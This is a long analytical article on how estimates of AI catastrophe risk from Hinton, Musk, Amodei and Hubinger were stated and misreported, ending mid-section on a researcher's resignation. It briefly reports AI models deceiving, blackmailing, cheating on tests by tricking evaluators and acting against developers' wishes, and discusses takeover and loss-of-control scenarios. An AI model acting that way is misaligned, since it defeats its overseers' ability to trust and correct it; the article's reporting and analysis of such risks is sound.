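Reporters weren't solely responsible for the switch from takeover to extinction, since Hinton had told Steven Bartlett in June 2025 that the same range was the chance of AI wiping people out. But the switch can double the reported risk of extinction. If half of all takeovers ended in extinction, a 10 to 20 percent chance of takeover would mean a 5 to 10 percent chance of extinction from takeover. The three-decade timeframe in Snoswell and colleagues matches the Guardian's version of the *Today* interview. By the time of their paper, Hinton had repeated the range several times since that interview, and the only deadline he had accepted was the 20 years that Nicholas Thompson suggested in July.

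A news report can also take its time horizon from a different forecast by the same person. PPC Land reported that Hinton expected superintelligent AI to arrive in 4 to 19 years, but warned in its headline of a "superintelligence takeover" within two decades. The headline applied his time frame for the arrival of such AI to what the AI might do afterward. If superintelligence arrived in year 19, a takeover could easily come later than year 20, or not at all.

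PPC Land also called the 4 to 19 years a significant acceleration from his estimates two years earlier. The odd endpoints look like an earlier range of 5 to 20 years with one year subtracted for the time that had passed. If so, Hinton's forecast had not changed. Other 2025 reports accurately presented his remarks as a repetition of earlier views. Nolan wrote that Hinton had "doubled down" on his concerns, and The Daily Beast wrote that he had "reiterated" his belief.

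### Reports from 2026

Hinton gave a lower number, with a stronger hedge, on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026. Victoria Derbyshire asked him about a claim that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. Hinton answered that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate but that nobody knew how to make a sensible one. He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1 percent. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that drew on Business Insider, attributes the claim Derbyshire raised to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, though it matches the one Evan Hubinger made.

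The article kept all of this, although its headline says that a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity is not scaremongering. It is less clear about time. Hinton said that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. According to 凤凰网科技, this is the period in which the catastrophe could happen. In the quoted words, Hinton doesn't say what would happen in that time. He had given a similar period on CBS for the arrival of superintelligence, so this may be another case where the dates from one forecast were applied to a different one.

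A month later, in a long interview with the Guardian, Hinton again gave 10 to 20 percent. 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on that interview, says the figure refers to extinction in the coming decades and quotes Hinton as saying that he was not predicting anything. It also says that in 2023 he first gave about 10 percent for catastrophic consequences, and that he raised the figure a year later. He may well have moved from 10 percent to a range of 10 to 20 between 2023 and his session with METR in June 2024. But the range he gave METR took other people's opinions into account, so the higher number doesn't show that he had found new reasons to worry.

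One of the plainest explanations of Hinton's figure is in an AI-generated article, *辛顿说AI有10%概率灭绝人类，这数字咋来的啊？* (桌面好物集, 2026), published on the Chinese portal Sina in December. It states that Hinton never presented the 10 percent as an exact statistical result and quotes his remark that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

| Report | Event | Horizon | Hedge | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
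| CBS News, April 2025 | AI takes control | "Eventually" | "Wild guess" dropped | 10 to 20% |
| Nolan, April 2025 | AI takes over | None | "Wild guess" kept | 10 to 20% |
| NDTV, April 2025 | AI takes over | None | "Wild guess" kept | 10 to 20% |
| TechSpot, April 2025 | AI takes control | "Eventually" | "Wild guess" kept | 10 to 20% |
| PPC Land, April 2025 | AI takes over | Two decades, in the headline | "Wild guess" kept | 10 to 20% |
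| FOX 5 NY, May 2025 | AI takes control | None | "Wild guess" dropped | 10 to 20% |
| Snoswell and colleagues, October 2025 | Extinction | Three decades | None | 10 to 20% |
| The Daily Beast, December 2025 | AI takes over the world | None | None | 10 to 20% |
| 凤凰网科技, September 2026 | Extinction | Perhaps ten years or less | Nobody knows how to estimate it | 10% |
| 字母榜, October 2026 | Extinction | Coming decades | Not a prediction | 10 to 20% |
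| 桌面好物集, December 2026 | Extinction | None | Nobody knows how to estimate it | 10% |

None of the eleven reports rounds the range up to "one in five". Duo Discover came closest in the earlier coverage, with "20% chance" in its newsletter's web address. The two articles that give only 10 percent follow Hinton, who gave that number on *Newsnight*.

With the reported horizons included, Hinton's figures imply a higher yearly risk in September 2026 than in December 2024. The earlier figure was 10 to 20 percent over 30 years. The later one was 10 percent in ten years, which implies between 1.4 and 3 times the yearly risk. Someone who saw only the headlines might conclude from the lower percentage that he had become less worried. Hinton came close to giving the ten-year horizon himself when he said his time frame had shrunk to perhaps ten years or less, but none of his quoted remarks on *Today*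 mention the 30 years, which make his earlier estimate look much milder.

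## Elon Musk's figures from 2024 to 2026

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later founded a competitor, xAI, which developed the chatbot Grok. Since March 2024 he has nearly always given a figure from 10 to 20 percent for the danger from AI, but the danger he describes has ranged from the end of humanity to AI that "goes bad".

| Occasion | Musk's words | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to Neuralink staff, reported November 2017 | "Maybe there's a five to 10 percent chance of success" | Making AI safe | None |
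| Abundance Summit, March 2024 | "About 10% or 20% or something like that" | AI ends humanity | None |
| Cannes Lions festival, June 19, 2024 | "10, 20 percent probability of something terrible happening" | "Annihilation or whatever" | None |
| *All-In* podcast, September 2024 | 20 percent risk of "human annihilation" | Annihilation | None |
| Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh, October 29, 2024 | "Some chance, which could be, 10 to 20%, that it goes bad" | AI "goes bad" | None |
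| Joe Rogan's podcast, February 28, 2025 | "Only 20% chance of annihilation" | Annihilation, perhaps also oppression | None |
| Interview with Senator Ted Cruz, March 17, 2025 | "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" | Killer robots annihilate humanity | "Five to ten years" |
| *The Economist*, July 2026 | "It's not zero" | Risk from AI and robots | None |

Musk's 2017 remark doesn't fit the later pattern. According to The Independent, he put the chance of making AI safe at 5 to 10 percent, just after showing a documentary about AI to the staff of Neuralink, his brain-implant company. The Next Web's *Elon Musk basically confirms AI is coming to eradicate the human race* (2017) took him to mean that AI would probably kill everyone. On that reading, his estimate of disaster fell from at least 90 percent to at most 20 percent in six and a half years. But unsafe AI wouldn't necessarily kill everyone,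 so the two figures may measure different things. He sounded more hopeful by November 2023, when he said AI would "most likely" have a positive effect, though he also compared it to a wish-granting genie and said such stories usually end badly (Fortune, 2023).

### What the 10 to 20 percent referred to

At the Abundance Summit, Musk gave his clearest description of the event whose probability he was estimating. He said there was some chance that AI "will end humanity" and that he probably agreed with Hinton about the number. Three months later, at an advertising festival in Cannes, he called the event "something terrible". The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Doubles Down on Free Speech* reports that he said "annihilation or whatever" when asked what that meant. Storyboard18's *Billionaire Elon Musk warns about “a crisis of meaning”* says he didn't elaborate, and TheWrap's *Cannes Lions* (2024)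 called the event a "global disaster", which people could survive.

Musk's wording in Riyadh was even vaguer. AI that "goes bad" could mean extinction, a permanent dictatorship or a series of ruinous cyberattacks. If annihilation alone had a 20 percent chance in September 2024, the chance of AI going bad in any way should have been at least 20 percent in October, but Musk gave 10 to 20 percent. He may have become slightly more optimistic within seven weeks, but more likely he was using the same number regardless of which bad outcome he had in mind.

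Quartz added a deadline to the figure Musk gave in Riyadh, reporting that AI could go bad by the end of the decade. The interviewer, Peter Diamandis, had asked about predictions of how capable AI would be by then, but Musk's quoted answer about risk gave no date. Reporters had similarly taken deadlines for Hinton's figure from his forecasts of AI progress.

Musk gave a time frame himself only in the Cruz interview, and sources disagree about his exact words. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, one of the hosts asks how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" is. Musk answers "Likely, maybe 10%", and gives the time frame as "Actually 10 years". The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes him as saying 20 percent, maybe 10, in five to ten years. The transcript probably omits a few words, because Musk next says that the glass is "80 to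 90% full", which only makes sense if he had given both 20 and 10 percent.

The horizon makes this forecast much more alarming than its percentage suggests. Its upper end, 20 percent over five years, is about 4.4 percent a year, roughly four times the yearly risk at its lower end or in the 20-year forecast that Hinton accepted that July. Musk's answer also concerned killer robots, which are only one way that AI might destroy humanity. If he meant it literally, his estimate of the total risk should have been higher, but he was probably just accepting the host's description of the danger.

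Cruz was still repeating the figure in September 2026. According to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’*, a host of the talk show asked what the Senate would do about researchers' warnings, and Cruz recalled that Musk had told him 10 to 20 percent. The article also says Musk prefers American killer robots to Chinese ones, but in the transcript it is an interviewer who says that.

### Recalculations without a calculation

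Musk's figures moved between 10 and 20 percent, and some reporters treated his remarks as fresh analysis. VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) reported that he had "re-calculated" his risk assessment at the Abundance Summit. Upstox (2024) wrote that he had "reassessed his cost-benefit calculation". A recalculation needs an earlier result and new input, but Musk's quoted remarks include neither, and he qualified his estimate with "or something like that".

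After Cannes, Business Insider found Musk "much more chipper" about AI. He told the audience that the glass was 80 percent full, but he still gave a 20 percent chance of something terrible, the same estimate as in March. A real change from 10 to 20 percent would be important because it would double the risk. But in the Cruz interview, Musk went from 20 to 10 in a single answer, so a move from one end of his range to the other between two interviews is almost no evidence that he has changed his mind.

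In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), the editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Musk of the 10 to 20 percent he had given Cruz and asked whether he had changed his view. Musk said the risk was still "not zero", but that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked again whether he still believed the number, he replied that in the long run everyone is dead, and talked about the heat death of the universe.

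Francis Fong, a technology commentator writing in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, nevertheless presented the 10 to 20 percent as Musk's own assessment in that interview. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript page, makes the same mistake. Its summary says Musk maintains the figure, but in the transcript the interviewer says it. Musk didn't dispute the number, so he may well still accept it. But his last recorded percentage in the table is from March 2025, and either page would lead a reader to think his latest figure was 16 months newer than it is. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported, right after Hinton's estimate for extinction, that Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%", but gave no date or period.

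### Musk agrees with Hinton, who agrees with Musk

In March 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton. In April 2025 Hinton told CBS, as Fortune reported, that he was in the position of "happening to agree with Elon Musk". Someone who sees both remarks could easily conclude that two well-informed people had each assessed the danger and reached 10 to 20 percent.

A second estimate adds information only if it can be wrong in different ways from the first. Suppose two people's estimates have equally large typical errors, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average of the two estimates is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

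n = 2 / (1 + ρ)

If the two people's errors are unrelated, n is 2. If one person copied the other, ρ is 1 and n is 1, so the second estimate adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.8, n is only about 1.1.

Musk's estimate must be fairly highly correlated with Hinton's. He named Hinton when he gave the figure in March 2024, and in Cannes he presented it as Hinton's own. But he was warning about AI years before Hinton was, and co-founding OpenAI gave him plenty of chances to form his own opinion. He may have already had a rough sense of the danger and adopted Hinton's figure as a respectable way to express it. Nobody can calculate ρ from a few interviews, but treating the two estimates as independent would require evidence that Musk arrived at 10 to 20 percent separately, and he hasn't described doing so.

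The range may not have been Hinton's when Musk first cited it. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which covered the Abundance Summit, lists Hinton at 10 percent within 20 years. Hinton gave METR his range of 10 to 20 percent that June, three months after Musk's remark. He could have used it earlier in a less noticed talk, or Musk could have remembered the 10 and added the 20 because he wasn't sure. Hinton said he had adjusted his estimate for the opinions of everybody he knew, and those might have included Musk's. That is speculation, but nothing in the two men's remarks rules it out.

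In April 2024, VCPost mistakenly reported that Hinton agreed with Musk, when Musk had cited Hinton. Hinton said nothing of the kind on CBS until a year later.

Musk and Hinton also agree less than sharing a number implies. Hinton's figure on CBS was the chance that AI takes control. Musk told *The Economist* that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years because AI would be further ahead of humans than humans are of chimpanzees, which puts his estimate of the chance of losing control above 50 percent. He is hopeful because he thinks the AI in charge will probably care about humanity.

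If AI takes charge with probability c and, once in charge, destroys humanity with probability d, the risk by this route is c × d. Musk puts c above 50 percent and the total risk at 10 to 20 percent, so d must be below 20 to 40 percent. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent corresponds to c, and Musk's to c × d. Musk may be imagining a handover that people accept, whereas Hinton was talking about AI taking control away from them, and they spoke 15 months apart. Even so, although they give the same percentage, they seem to disagree about whether people will stay in charge.

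### Eighty percent good, twenty percent annihilation

Musk often pairs the chance of a good future with the chance of a bad one. Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024) reports that on *All-In* he gave an 80 percent chance of immense prosperity, with no shortage of goods and services, and a 20 percent risk of annihilation. In episode 2281 of Joe Rogan's podcast, which MuskWiki dates to February 28, 2025, he said the future is "either going to be super awesome or super bad".

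The two numbers add up to 100 percent, so they leave no room for outcomes in between. AI might enrich its owners while most people lose their jobs, or cause a war that kills millions and leaves billions alive. It might also improve more slowly than Musk expects and change the world about as much as the internet did. The Spectator raises one such possibility by asking how well the native peoples of Australia and the United States did after newcomers with better technology displaced them, since they survived but few of them would have said that everyone prospered.

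Musk also mentions outcomes that don't fit the division. Sportskeeda quotes him warning Rogan about an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone. Most people would presumably survive under such a tyranny, yet he brought it up right after giving a 20 percent chance of annihilation. In 2026 he said a world war could prevent the age of abundance and job losses would make for a "bumpy road".

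Business Insider's article first gives the 20 percent as the risk of annihilation, and later as the chance that helpful robots cause a "crisis of meaning". Business Insider probably mixed up two parts of the conversation. When Musk talked to Cruz, he described finding fulfillment as a problem for people with a much higher standard of living, so it was part of the good future.

Leaving out the middle can distort the estimate in either direction. Someone might believe there is a 10 percent chance of annihilation, a 30 percent chance of something bad but survivable, and a 60 percent chance of prosperity. If they may name only two outcomes, they could say 90 percent good and 10 percent bad, or 60 percent good and 40 percent bad. A listener who takes "bad" to mean extinction will then think the risk of it is anywhere from 10 to 40 percent. Musk's answer to Cruz has a small gap of this kind, since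 he put annihilation at 10 percent and extreme prosperity at 80, which leaves 10 percent unassigned.

Musk may have meant the 80/20 split only loosely. In the same interview with Cruz, he said that the problems he had found in federal spending were "80% waste, 20% fraud", and later that they were 80 percent incompetence and 20 percent malice. He gave the same ratio for three unrelated questions, which suggests that he uses it to mean something like "mostly". This doesn't make his optimism wrong, but it is a good reason not to enter the 20 percent into a formula as though he had calculated it.

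Fortune (2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, avoided giving an exact probability of human extinction and was equally skeptical of Musk's forecast that money will no longer matter by 2036.

### Whether the good outweighs the bad

At the Abundance Summit, Musk went on to say that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". He gave no values for the two scenarios. If p is the chance of annihilation, G is how much better than today the good future would be, and L is how much worse annihilation would be, then going ahead beats leaving things as they are when:

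G > L × p / (1 − p)

If the chance of annihilation is 20 percent, Musk's conclusion requires the good future to be more than a quarter as good as annihilation is bad. At 10 percent, it would have to be more than a ninth as good. The difference between the ends of his range therefore matters a great deal to his conclusion. His argument depends on comparing abundance with extinction, but he didn't make that comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone can make it sensibly.

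It also assumes that the alternative to building AI now is never building it. Suppose that ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent. Waiting would then gain 0.1 × (G + L), but the age of abundance would start ten years later. Building AI now could still be better than never building it, but much worse than waiting.

By 2026 Musk had another reason, telling *The Economist* that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance for all. This is far too weak a test for taking a risk, since it would allow a 49 percent chance of annihilation. Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he answered. It isn't clear whether the "yes" meant he would board. His main point was that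 a passenger can refuse to fly, while he sees no way to stop AI.

In the same interview, Musk also said people could try to minimize the probability of the bad outcome. He proposed that the leading companies talk every week or two and let competitors test new models for a week or two before release. If these measures would reduce the danger, his estimate ought to depend on whether companies adopt them, but he has never given separate figures for the two cases.

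Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99.999999 percent, thought Musk's estimate was "a bit too conservative". TechRadar also quotes him asking why Musk wanted to pursue the technology anyway. If the reason was fear that competitors would get there first, Yampolskiy said, "uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad, no matter who makes it". This is right if nobody can control such a system. But if the chance of control depends on how carefully the builder works, it matters who gets there first, and any developer who believes he is the most careful, as every developer can, has an argument for racing.

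The Spectator instead questions the number itself, asking how Musk can assign probabilities to the behavior of something more intelligent than all of humanity, which nobody could second-guess. But people can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps. Musk told *The Economist* that the chess program Stockfish would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, and anyone can be confident of that without knowing a single move. That prediction depends on knowing that Stockfish is trying to win, whereas the aims of future AI are uncertain. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt a precise number, and equally to doubt confident optimism.

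### Warnings from the owner of an AI company

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, noted that Musk was raising billions of dollars for xAI when he gave his warning in Riyadh. His financial interest could bias the estimate in either direction, because a low figure reassures customers and regulators, while a high one makes the product sound powerful and makes a developer who promises safety more attractive. Musk says the best protection is to train AI to be truthful and curious, and he promotes Grok in the same terms.

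His record doesn't show which pull is stronger. He sounded gloomiest in 2017, before he had xAI to promote, and he signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a slowdown. When Minton Beddoes brought up the letter, he said he had been only one of many signatories. His fears appear to have shrunk as his stake in AI grew, but AI itself and many people's views of it also changed a great deal over those years.

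Musk's interests probably affect his conclusions more than they affect his risk percentage. He borrowed at least part of that percentage from Hinton, who had left Google and had no AI company to promote. Musk himself chose to look on the bright side, in his first long interview since SpaceX had listed its shares, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says this choice "conveniently serves his own interests". Minton Beddoes said that SpaceX appeared, from its prospectus, to expect the overwhelming majority of its revenue to come from AI.

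He also seems unusually willing to accept the risk. In Cannes he said he had reconciled himself to a bad outcome by asking whether he would want to be around to see humanity's annihilation, and deciding that he probably would. He called this fatalism. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he said much the same in July 2025, when xAI launched Grok 4. This attitude probably makes a 20 percent chance of annihilation easier for him to accept than for most of the people who would share the risk.

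## Dario Amodei's 25 percent

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI, and he warns about the technology it develops. He helped document the scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and training. He has given percentages for an AI disaster since 2023. He also writes long essays about the danger, so readers can compare the numbers he gives in interviews with his more carefully worded writing.

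| Occasion | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune Brainstorm Tech, July 2023 | "This will go wrong" | "Maybe 10% or 20%" |
| Interview, probably October 2023 | A catastrophe for human civilization | 10 to 25% |
| Axios AI+ DC Summit, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Bloomberg film, June 2026 | Civilizational collapse, in the interviewer's words | 10 to 25%, also from the interviewer |

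None of these figures comes with a time period. A 25 percent risk works out to about 2.8 percent a year over ten years, or about 1 percent a year over thirty.

### The range from 2023

At a Fortune conference in Utah in July 2023, Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about existential risk. Amodei sorted the dangers of AI into three groups. The first was problems that already existed, such as bias and misinformation. The second was misuse, since he thought that within a couple of years people would be able to do "very bad things" with models that were good at science and biology. The third was that, later on, models that act on their own might become hard to stop. He called existential risk "the extreme end of that".

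Kahn then asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). He had just described existential risk as the far end of one of three groups of risks, so "go wrong" probably included many outcomes that humanity would survive.

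The better-known range of 10 to 25 percent probably dates from that October. The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82* (2023), a podcast interview with Amodei, has a 35-second chapter called "Will AI destroy humanity?" and, almost 40 minutes later, a chapter of nearly three minutes called "Probability of AI Catastrophe". CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, an undated article about an interview with Amodei, gives the full range as the chance of a catastrophe with far-reaching consequences for human civilization. Its headline includes only the upper figure.

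By June 2025, the event being estimated had become narrower. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and reported that Amodei had publicly given a figure for it.

### The exchange at the Axios summit

On September 17, 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei interviewed Amodei and fellow Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on stage in Washington. VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said. He then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

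Axios' *Amodei on AI* explains p(doom) as the probability that things go badly with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Amodei replaced that wording with his own phrase, which could cover extinction, a permanent dictatorship or an engineered plague that kills millions.

In the quoted answer, Amodei doesn't say which outcomes he had in mind, but they may include risks discussed elsewhere in the interview. According to Axios (2025), he said that letting American companies sell chips to China could be the "most disastrous national security decision" of the presidential term. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reports that he also talked about white-collar jobs disappearing within one to five years. The interview also covered models acting against their developers' wishes, including some that had learned to cheat on tests by writing programs that trick the evaluator.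 Clark described Anthropic's efforts to look inside its models and find out what drives their behavior.

Amodei's 25 percent probably doesn't include job losses, although Windows Central's headline links it to "job losses and security risks". In January 2026 he wrote that he thought AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If he expects that, he must give it a probability well above 25 percent, so it can't be one of the outcomes that together have a 25 percent chance. He may have been counting something worse, such as unemployment so severe that governments fall.

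The security risks and the risk of models acting on their own fit better, and including them makes a large difference to the implied chance of extinction. Suppose that the 25 percent covers three independent and equally likely disasters: AI systems acting on their own, terrorists using AI to kill on a huge scale, and a government using it to seize power. The chance of each would be:

1 − (1 − 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 9.1 percent

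If the first were the only one that could end in extinction, and did so half the time, the chance of extinction would be about 4.6 percent. These inputs are invented, and Amodei might put nearly all of his 25 percent on extinction, but nothing he said on stage rules out the lower figure.

Amodei's two numbers add up to 100, like Musk's 80 and 20, so he was probably splitting the future roughly into good and bad.

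### What reporters made of the answer

Axios quoted Amodei's words accurately. Other reports included the quotation but added their own description of the event he was estimating. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* says he put the chance of a "society-ending disaster" at 25 percent. It also says that by "badly" he meant threats to societal systems, existential risks, misuse and runaway outcomes. That list covers more than a society-ending disaster, and the writer appears to have supplied it himself.

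Windows Central, by contrast, moved the claim closer to extinction. Its headline is about jobs and security, but its closing paragraphs refer to a 25 percent chance of "AI dooming us all". The Forecasting Research Institute later presented the figure as a 25 percent chance of human extinction.

None of these reports calls the figure a calculation. TechRadar comes closest, praising Amodei's framing because it "quantifies the uncertainty", but the number only expresses how likely he thinks a bad outcome is. A listener can't tell whether he would be equally comfortable with 15 or 40. A range, such as the one he had given two years earlier, would show more of his uncertainty.

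Axios added that Amodei had given the 25 percent figure before. It was the top of his earlier range, so the summit answer looks like a restatement. Someone who knew only the "10% or 20%" from July 2023 might instead conclude that he had become more worried. Either is possible, since he didn't say on stage whether he had changed his mind.

A year later, Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, told Axios in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that Anthropic's founder had estimated how likely his own technology was to "disrupt — or even endanger — humanity". Disrupting humanity is very different from endangering it, and Amodei considers the first close to certain. That September, Axios again quoted "really, really badly" correctly, but listed it with Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction.

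### "25% is too high"

Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Amodei at Anthropic's headquarters on April 30, 2026, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent. Bloomberg released the film, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), on June 10.

Near the end of the film, Chang tells Amodei he has said there is "roughly a 10 to 25% chance of civilizational collapse", according to the transcript published with *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a copy of the film. She asks whether something Anthropic built could be the cause. He says he certainly hopes not, and attributes "that probability" to the technology itself and to the existence of many countries and companies, with new ones appearing to fill any gap.

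Amodei went on to explain where the range came from, so he accepted it more clearly than Musk accepted his own old figure when *The Economist* put it to him. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a page about the extended interview, says in its summary that he "estimated" the chance and "reaffirmed" it. The second word is fairer, because he didn't produce a new estimate. The AI Corner's newsletter *Dario Amodei's full picture* gives the whole range in its text, but its subtitle refers to "a 25% collapse bet".

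Amodei compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its competitors but still can't guarantee that its planes will never crash. Chang pointed out that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. "That's right," Amodei said. "25% is too high." He then said that Anthropic was trying to make the probability much lower, so he meant that the danger is too great to accept, not that he had overestimated it.

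The comparison with airlines leaves out the fact that a passenger can choose the safest airline, whereas everyone is exposed to every AI developer at once. Suppose that five developers pose equal and independent risks that together make a 25 percent chance of disaster. Each developer then poses a risk of about 5.6 percent. If one of them becomes ten times safer and the others don't change, the total falls only to about 21 percent.

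Amodei responds that Anthropic makes its competitors more careful, because they copy its precautions or look bad if they don't. If he is right, the company reduces the total risk by much more than its own share. Its success could also push competitors to move faster, which would raise the risk. According to the summary of the extended interview, he argued that Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it, but he gave no numbers for either effect.

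Amodei also complained to Chang that his prediction about jobs always gets cut down to three seconds. He said his full statement was that he didn't know what would happen and was giving "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". If he means his 25 percent risk figure the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which would allow anything from 2.5 percent to certainty.

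In the autumn he continued to warn about AI, mostly without percentages. *The making of Anthropic*, a page that collects his interviews, recounts that in September he told the UN Security Council about two main dangers, misuse and loss of control, and called on the industry to work together to "pace the frontier". Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that he warned the same month that AI might be only six to twelve months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents that seizes control of the whole internet. Unlike his 25 percent estimate, this warning includes a timeframe, but it does not include a probability.

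### The January 2026 essay

In January, between the Axios summit and the Bloomberg interview, Amodei published his longest discussion of the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In it, he urges readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. This may explain why he hates the term p(doom).

He is also careful about what he is claiming. "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," he writes. He defines the AI that worries him as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies, and he considers what a national security adviser would fear if such a "country of geniuses" appeared around 2027. He names five dangers:

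- the AI systems have hostile goals of their own;
- terrorists or other destructive people use them to kill;
- a dictator or a company uses them to seize power;
- they cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth;
- the speed of change destabilizes society in other ways.

This is the closest thing to a list of what "really, really badly" might include, though he wrote it four months after the summit and doesn't link it to the 25 percent figure.

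Amodei argues against two extreme views of the first danger. He says developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat, so he rejects the view that AI trained to follow instructions can't go rogue. He also rejects the view that training AI to pursue many kinds of goals will inevitably teach it to seek power, which is a stronger version of Hinton's argument about subgoals. He calls this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. He thinks its proponents wrongly assume an AI focused on one narrow goal, when real models have a jumble of humanlike motives.

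Amodei thinks models will develop many strange behaviors, and that some will be both persistent and destructive. A model might learn rebellion from science fiction, for example, or conclude that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals. He rejects the idea that misalignment, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but he calls it a real risk with "a measurable probability".

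Nobody has measured the probability, and Amodei gives no figure for it in this discussion. He seems to mean only that it isn't negligible. Together, his phrases suggest a chance between a few percent and 50 percent. The 25 percent he gave in an interview falls within that range, but so do 5 percent and 45 percent.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei writes "autonomy" instead of "AI takeover" or "everyone dies", which makes the danger easier to ignore. He also quotes Yudkowsky's reply that an AI that wants a hundred things has as much use for power as one that wants a single thing. This is a good answer to one of Amodei's reasons for doubting the pessimists, but it doesn't address his other reason, that predictions about AI from first principles have often been wrong.

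Amodei's optimism is also conditional, since he believes the risks can be overcome and "our odds are good" if people act "decisively and carefully". He has never said whether his 25 percent assumes such care. Someone who expected a 10 percent risk with careful action and a 40 percent risk without it, and who thought careful action as likely as not, would also say 25 percent. Those two estimates would be far more useful to a legislator than the single figure, because the difference between them is how much careful action would reduce the risk.

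Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column on the essay included this condition, reporting that Amodei expected civilization-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention". The only percentages it quoted from him on the dangers were about jobs.

### The securities filing

Anthropic published its filing to sell shares on October 26, 2026. A company going public must describe what could hurt its investors, and Ortutay counted 93 pages of these risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Anthropic warns in the filing that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its own models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

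*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls these some of the most extreme risk factors in the history of public offerings. None of the passages the three reporters quote gives a probability.

The State of AI, a website about the industry, points out that the risk factors in a stock filing are statements made under legal liability to people deciding whether to buy the stock, while talk about extinction had done Anthropic little harm before its filing and had even helped its brand. The liability makes the filing better evidence than such talk that Anthropic's management takes the danger seriously. But investors can sue over a risk that a company left out and have little reason to sue over one that never happened. Lawyers therefore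 include remote dangers along with likely ones, which makes the filing poor evidence of how large management thinks the danger is.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed in September how lawyers would word a warning that the company might end civilization, and included a draft. Investors also had little reason to ask for a percentage. Malek said he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about a failure like CrowdStrike's faulty update, which wiped out a good part of the security company's market value. Axios remarked that "existential risk is hard to hedge", whereas a shareholder can sell or insure against a loss like CrowdStrike's.

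## Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" in September 2026

In a post on the social network X seven weeks before Anthropic published its filing, Evan Hubinger estimated the probability of human extinction. He was replying to a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which means he works on getting AI systems to act in accordance with human goals and values.

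### The resignation and the reply

The colleague, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. The blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that he moved to Anthropic in July 2026, which would mean he spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI. On the evening of September 8, he announced his departure in seven posts. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that AI developers earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said executives and senior researchers tried to sound sensible in the press but told him in private that they were afraid. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

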